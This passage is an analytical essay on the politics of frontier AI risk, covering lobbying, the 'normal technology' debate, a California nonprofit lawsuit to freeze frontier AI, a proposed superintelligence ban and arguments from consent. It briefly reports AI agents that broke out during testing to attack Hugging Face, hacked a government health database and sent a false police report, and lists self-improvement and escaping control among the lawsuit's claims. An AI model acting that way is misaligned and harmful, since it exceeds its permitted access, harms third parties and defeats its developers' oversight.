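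Lobbying spending has grown as well. OpenAI reported $1.76 million of federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 a year earlier, and Anthropic $720,000, up from $280,000. Meta spent more than $24 million. These totals show who could get a meeting, but not much about what they asked for. Campaign donations are more revealing because they went to opposite sides. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group backing candidates who favour AI safeguards, while Greg Brockman was a leading donor to a group that opposes strict rules. If both companies thought safety laws would protect them from competition, they would have had little reason to fund opposing campaigns.

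In October, Anthropic circulated a draft safety bill that would have overridden state AI laws. Curi reports that the company had broadly opposed such overrides, and that one of its policy officials later walked back parts of the bill. Anthropic says it accepts overriding state laws only if a rigorous federal law replaces them. That position is defensible, but a large company selling in fifty states would want a single federal law anyway. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, suspects OpenAI of wanting the same thing and calls its proposals vague.

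Defenders of the developers point out that few industries ask for binding limits on themselves. VandeHei and Allen find this remarkable, and write that "maybe we should believe them". But they note that there were no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay. While the administration's adviser opposes a law, a company risks very little by asking for one. Support for a state bill that might pass next month is better evidence of sincerity, and so is a self-imposed delay. Barrett wrote in September that Amodei ought to slow his own company if he thought the pace should slow. Anthropic's six-week training delay in November was a small step of that kind.

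Hallas (2026) reports in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks also suggested somebody had "orchestrated" Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. That is hard to believe without evidence, because Coxon left before his Anthropic shares vested and condemned the company shortly before it sold shares to the public.

### How fast AI will change things

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue, without accusing anyone of bad faith, that AI is normal in the way that electricity and the internet are. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they say they expect its effects to be large but to take decades. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people decide to use them, and organisations rearrange their work to get the benefit. Each step can go only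 so fast, and better models speed up only the first. They cite a finding that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that superintelligence, as usually described, is incoherent, and that people can keep control of AI without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs. They would rather make society resilient to many kinds of attacks and accidents. They argue that drastic measures would make things much worse if AI is a normal technology, because the likely harms would then be familiar ones such as inequality. A reviewer for the law journal Jotwell points out that they oppose only the more aggressive safety laws, and that their argument is compatible with laws on deepfakes or lost jobs.

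If they are right, the first premise of the developers' argument needs revising. The stakes would still be large, but the changes would come slowly enough for institutions to correct mistakes, and it would matter much less which company was ahead in a given year.

Since Narayanan and Kapoor wrote their essay, AI's abilities have grown faster than most sceptics expected, as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis showed. In November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards, though VandeHei and Allen report that the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power. Narayanan and Kapoor never predicted that abilities would stall. As they explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable, so neither impressive models nor disappointing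 ones show whether they are right.

Their forecast about adoption has held up better. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026) finds that people are adopting generative AI in a way so ordinary that it is boring. Drugs still have to go through clinical trials, however quickly a model proposes them. Amodei accepts such limits too, but he and Narayanan disagree about how tight they are.

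AI research itself is the main exception. Anthropic can let Claude write most of its code without waiting for institutions such as hospitals or courts to adopt it. If AI improves AI inside a few companies, progress could accelerate a great deal before the slower parts of the economy can restrain it. The bottlenecks that delay AI's benefits also don't delay harms that happen before adoption. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, broke out during testing.

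Narayanan (2026) allowed for this in *What will be left for us to work on?*, telling a machine learning conference in July that the framework holds "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. He takes that possibility seriously but isn't especially worried about it. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a new research group that will try to measure progress towards self-improvement. They think most forecasts rely too heavily on tasks where a computer can check the answer. When they had frontier agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the resulting papers. A computer can check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so both results can be right.

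Their test is the best evidence that AI can't yet take over all of AI research. But it doesn't show that AI must do all of the research to speed up progress further, and Amodei says that AI's growing role has already made progress drastically faster since the summer. The researchers plan to repeat the test as models improve, which will be a fairer way to settle the matter than arguing about the word "normal".

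Much also depends on how people treat unlikely outcomes. Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome and give no probabilities. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil discuss whether an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50% and Erdil at about 20%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, yet he agrees with Kokotajlo that society needs a serious plan now.

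Let p be the probability of such an explosion, G the good that a drastic precaution would do if it happens, and H the harm the precaution would do if AI stays normal. The precaution is worth taking when

p × G > (1 − p) × H.

With Kokotajlo's estimate of 50%, G only has to exceed H. With Erdil's 20%, G has to be more than four times H. That condition is easy to meet for outside audits and much harder to meet for a ban lasting decades. Someone who thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right can therefore support much of what Amodei proposes.

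### When a useful warning is true

In the 1970s and 1980s the chemical company DuPont was the world's largest maker of CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that CFCs would damage the ozone layer. DuPont fought regulation for years, then came out in favour of international limits in 1986. By then it stood to gain from a treaty, which would create a market for substitutes it was well placed to sell, but CFCs really were destroying the ozone layer.

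DuPont's interest was a good reason to look for other evidence, and that evidence confirmed the claim. Critics of the AI companies also have interests. Venture capitalists like Sacks tend to profit when start-ups face few rules, and CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* quotes Sacks calling the public's fear "a panic".

Some of the other evidence about AI comes from scientists who don't work for the developers. Yoshua Bengio warns of extinction even though this means his life's work may have been harmful, and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with him, left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely. The machine learning researchers in the 2022 survey, most of whom did not work for a frontier developer, also took the risk seriously. Scientists do like to think their field is important, and only about one in six of those invited to take the survey answered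 it. Even so, the marketing and capture charges explain very little of what these people say.

Anyone with the right instruments could measure chlorine over Antarctica, so governments could check the danger to the ozone layer without relying on DuPont, and they negotiated the limits themselves. By contrast, the most worrying evidence about AI comes from unreleased models. VandeHei and Allen report that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' strongest models can no longer be released safely, and outsiders have few ways to find out whether those employees are right. Karpf's question about who pays the evaluators therefore matters even to people who believe everything in Amodei's essay.

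## Who may take such a risk, as argued in court and in Congress

Someone who believes everything the developers say about the danger can still ask who gave them permission to take the risk. Four nonprofits raised that question in San Francisco Superior Court on 12 November 2026. In Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they set out the companies' own warnings and agree with them: "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong."

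The consumer group Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Their complaint is about a danger to everyone. It does not rely on a promise, unlike Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI, which claimed that the company's founders had broken one.

The California nonprofits want two court orders, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). One would bar the AI companies from developing or deploying AI more capable than the best they had on the day of the filing. The other would stop them from letting AI systems independently conduct or direct research on more capable systems. The companies could still sell their existing models.

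### How the claim works

California's Unfair Competition Law forbids business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. A plaintiff can point to a breach of some other law and treat it as unfair competition. The nonprofits rely partly on public nuisance, which means a substantial and unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as its health. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices they call unlawful:

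- recursive self-improvement
- developing human-level AI or superintelligence
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

Private plaintiffs can use this law only if they have lost money or property. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that the nonprofits claim they diverted resources from other work to deal with the threat. That may be enough, because in 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted a similar loss from a doctors' association suing an insurer. Private plaintiffs can win court orders and refunds under the law but not damages, which suits groups that only want the companies to stop.

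Much of the complaint's opening consists of quotations. In 2015 Sam Altman said that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies in the meantime. In 2025 Dario Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25%. Musk has spoken of "civilization destruction", and a Google DeepMind paper mentions harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". Mark Zuckerberg's 2025 letter on superintelligence didn't mention losing control of it, but he has elsewhere listed keeping it under human control among his concerns. The nonprofits also cite Anthropic's prospectus, which warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

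These statements make it awkward for the companies to deny the danger in court, but don't prove as much as the nonprofits need. Altman's remark sounds like a joke, though he was serious about the danger elsewhere that year. Amodei's 25% covers more than extinction, and it was his estimate for all AI, including AI his company doesn't build. A court deciding whether a practice is an unreasonable nuisance also weighs its harm against its usefulness, so the companies can cite their claims about medicine.

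Anthropic could also argue that its presence makes the world safer. That defence is weaker here than usual because the order would also bind its main American rivals, so the judge would not need to decide whether Anthropic is more careful than OpenAI. But the order would not bind developers in China or smaller American companies such as Safe Superintelligence, so the argument that somebody will build the technology anyway would still have some force.

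The nonprofits also describe past harm. Besides the July attack on Hugging Face, they list AI agents that tried to hack a university's digital library, got into an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. This is their strongest evidence, and it best supports a narrower order. A judge could require a company to keep its agents off the open internet during tests without freezing what its next model can do.

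Pascal Hetzscholdt (2026) makes a similar point in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, one of the first detailed commentaries on the case. He finds the evidence of control problems substantial but this particular order much harder to justify. He thinks the nonprofits wrongly assume that people can't control a system they don't fully understand. Nobody can predict exactly how aircraft or drugs will behave either, and regulators allow them because people can test and monitor the risks. The title of Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* suggests that lawyers were already doubtful about suing to prevent an AI catastrophe.

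Courts have ruled both ways on using nuisance law against industries. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a ruling that three companies had created a public nuisance by promoting lead paint for use inside houses. That case shows that nuisance law can apply to a whole industry's product, though the paint had already been on the walls for decades. In 2011 the US Supreme Court refused to let several states use federal nuisance law to cap power companies' carbon emissions, because Congress had given that job to the Environmental Protection Agency. Congress has given no agency the job of approving frontier AI, so the developers can't rely directly on that reasoning. A judge may still think that legislators should decide whether to halt an industry's work.

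Meta declined to comment on the suit, and the other companies did not immediately respond, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). As of 13 November, Bot Mutiny found no ruling and no response in court from any defendant.

OpenAI's reply to an earlier case gives some idea of how the companies may respond. Florida sued OpenAI in June over harm to ChatGPT's users, and in September asked the judge to bar it from developing new models without outside oversight. A spokesperson answered that OpenAI had paused training its most capable models and wanted to work with states on policies for "the entire AI industry – not just one company". The nonprofits' suit partly meets that objection because it names five companies. In October eight more states, including Arizona and West Virginia, filed coordinated suits against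 OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) compares these suits to the states' earlier claims against Meta. The eight states want penalties, and an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that the models are aligned with human values.

Other plaintiffs are suing for the opposite reason. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes an antitrust case, filed in September, that accuses those companies of coordinating to slow AI down at the expense of paying subscribers. A company could in principle lose both kinds of case and be held liable for racing as well as for agreeing not to race. Only legislators can settle whether the public wants these companies to race or to slow down.

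### The bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). The bill has not become law. In early December Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in the Senate and again urged a pause and a ban, Newsweek reported.

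The developers' own November warnings about losing human control support much of the case made by the bill's sponsors. But the developers want limits that loosen as safeguards improve, while the bill starts with a prohibition.

Reason's title states its objection. A law that applies only once superintelligence exists may come too late, so the bill also covers systems that show signs of leading to it. The earlier those signs appear, the more likely the ban is to cover software that people already use without much danger. Narrowing the list of signs would reduce that problem, but it could miss a system that does lead to superintelligence.

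The other main objection is about China. Supporters can answer, as Lifland does, that stopping first would show the United States is serious, though it would also give up something to bargain with.

In November Casar called a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, a priority for the next Congress. This ban is similar to the second order the nonprofits want and the order the eight states are seeking. It would still let people improve AI themselves, so a developer that is sincere about keeping people involved would lose less by accepting it than by accepting a broader one.

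### The argument from consent

The lawsuit and the bill both draw on a moral argument that doesn't depend on the outcome of either. Joe Carlsmith accepts a version of this argument. He thinks no private company should be in a position to impose this risk, though he works for one that does.

The argument starts from the claim that exposing people to a serious risk of death without their agreement wrongs them unless something justifies it. By their own leaders' estimates, frontier developers are helping to expose everyone alive to such a risk, and hardly any of those people have agreed to it. The developers' good intentions don't make up for that lack of agreement. A doctor who secretly tests a promising drug on her patients wrongs them even if she means to cure them and the drug works.

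Taken literally, the argument forbids too much. The philosopher Robert Nozick pointed out in 1974 that many ordinary actions put other people at some risk, so a rule against every risk that others haven't accepted would make normal life impossible. Eight billion people will also never all consent to the same risk. A more reasonable version would instead require authorisation from an institution that answers to the people at risk and can refuse.

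A developer that thinks it lowers the total risk has a better defence. Doctors may operate on an unconscious patient without consent, because waiting would be worse for him and nobody can ask him. If Anthropic makes catastrophe less likely, most people would presumably want it to carry on. But developers can ask governments for consent. Without an outside authority, the company also decides for itself whether it is lowering the risk, and Shaya Zarkesh's account of Anthropic suggests how easily sincere people could get that wrong.

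### Risks that the law already allows

Defenders of the developers can reply that other industries endanger people who never agreed to the risk. Power stations pollute the air and lorries kill pedestrians, yet few people think their owners need everyone's permission. The nonprofits write that no other industry is allowed to treat its unsafe products, "much less ones that could kill us all", as inevitable. That claim is too sweeping, because carmakers sold cars for decades before governments imposed many safety requirements.

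The comparison does show that legal permission can stand in for individual consent. However, that permission usually comes with limits. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has suggested that an industry should not normally expose a member of the public to more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Spread evenly over the ten years, 10% is

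1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 1.05% per year,

or about a hundred times the British limit. The risk over the whole decade would have to be below about 0.1% to fall within it, and that is before giving any extra weight to the fact that everyone would die at once.

Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement about the whole industry, and no regulator would treat it as a measurement. Engineers can estimate the risk from a reactor partly by studying how often its parts fail, but nobody has a comparable method for superintelligence. A nuclear operator also has to show that a plant is safe before starting it. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but nobody has to approve a model before a company trains it. The developers may well be acting legally, but they don't have the kind of permission that a drug company or a nuclear operator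 needs.

### The people waiting for cures

Choosing not to build AI also affects people who have no say in the decision. If AI would bring the cures Amodei expects, some patients would die during a delay they hadn't consented to.

This is a weak defence of a founder, because someone who never starts an AI company doesn't wrong the sick any more than someone who never studies medicine. It is a stronger argument against a ban, because a government that imposes one stops others from providing the cures.

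Suppose advanced AI would eventually prevent half of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur each year. Delaying it by a year would then lead to 30 million more deaths, or 0.375% of the 8 billion people alive. Counting only those people, the delay would save lives on balance if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.375 percentage points. If that chance is 10%, a year of successful work on alignment could plausibly lower it by that much. A twenty-year ban would have to lower it by 7.5 points, which is most of the risk. The objection that a ban would delay cures is therefore a much stronger argument for eventually ending a ban than for never starting one.

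The totals also don't show that people disagree about the gamble. Someone with a fatal illness may want to take it, while her healthy neighbour doesn't. She can accept an experimental drug for herself but not a risk of extinction for him, and he can't fairly decide alone that she must wait. Since any policy will put some people at risk against their will, they have good reason to want someone they can vote out to make the decision.

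### Asking for rules

Several developers have asked for that kind of decision, as Amodei's outline for legislation and OpenAI's answer to Florida show. These requests count against the charge that the companies want to keep the choice to themselves. But the developers are building the technology before that decision has been made.

Developers can also point out that elected officials know about the warnings and have not stopped development. President Trump supports rapid development and has settled for a voluntary accord. A government's decision to allow something is a kind of authorisation. But Congress's silence is weak evidence of approval, because the industry has spent heavily on lobbying and Democrats who want regulation have just won back control.

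Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that Musk's SpaceXAI is challenging a California law that requires companies to publish summaries of their training data. The company argues that the law breaches its right to free speech, and legal experts fear that a ruling in its favour could threaten other transparency laws. People can't give informed consent to a risk, or instruct their representatives about it, if they know little about what the companies are building. Stephany Kim argues in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public needs greater transparency into how generative AI systems are built* that the companies "shouldn't also be the ones deciding what the public gets to know".

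### What the polls show

In an AP-NORC poll of US adults published on 8 October 2026, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026).

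Sampling error can't explain results like these. In a random sample of 1,000 people, a figure of 64% has a margin of error of about three points. The wording matters more, because people with different views can give the same answer. Someone who says AI is moving too fast may want a six-month delay, a permanent ban or only fewer data centres. "Somewhat concerned" includes people who worry about extinction but would still accept the risk.

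Consent is permission for something specific, given by a person who understands it and could have said no. A poll can't show that people have consented or refused, because answering a poll neither gives nor withholds permission. Using a chatbot isn't consent either, since someone who asks Claude to improve a letter isn't accepting a risk of extinction for herself, let alone for her neighbours.

The polls are better evidence against the claim, which developers might like to make, that the public has quietly accepted the risk in return for the benefits. They also give legislators a reason to take up the question. An American majority can tell Congress to license or ban frontier AI, but it can't accept a risk of death on behalf of people in Lagos or Jakarta, who have no vote.
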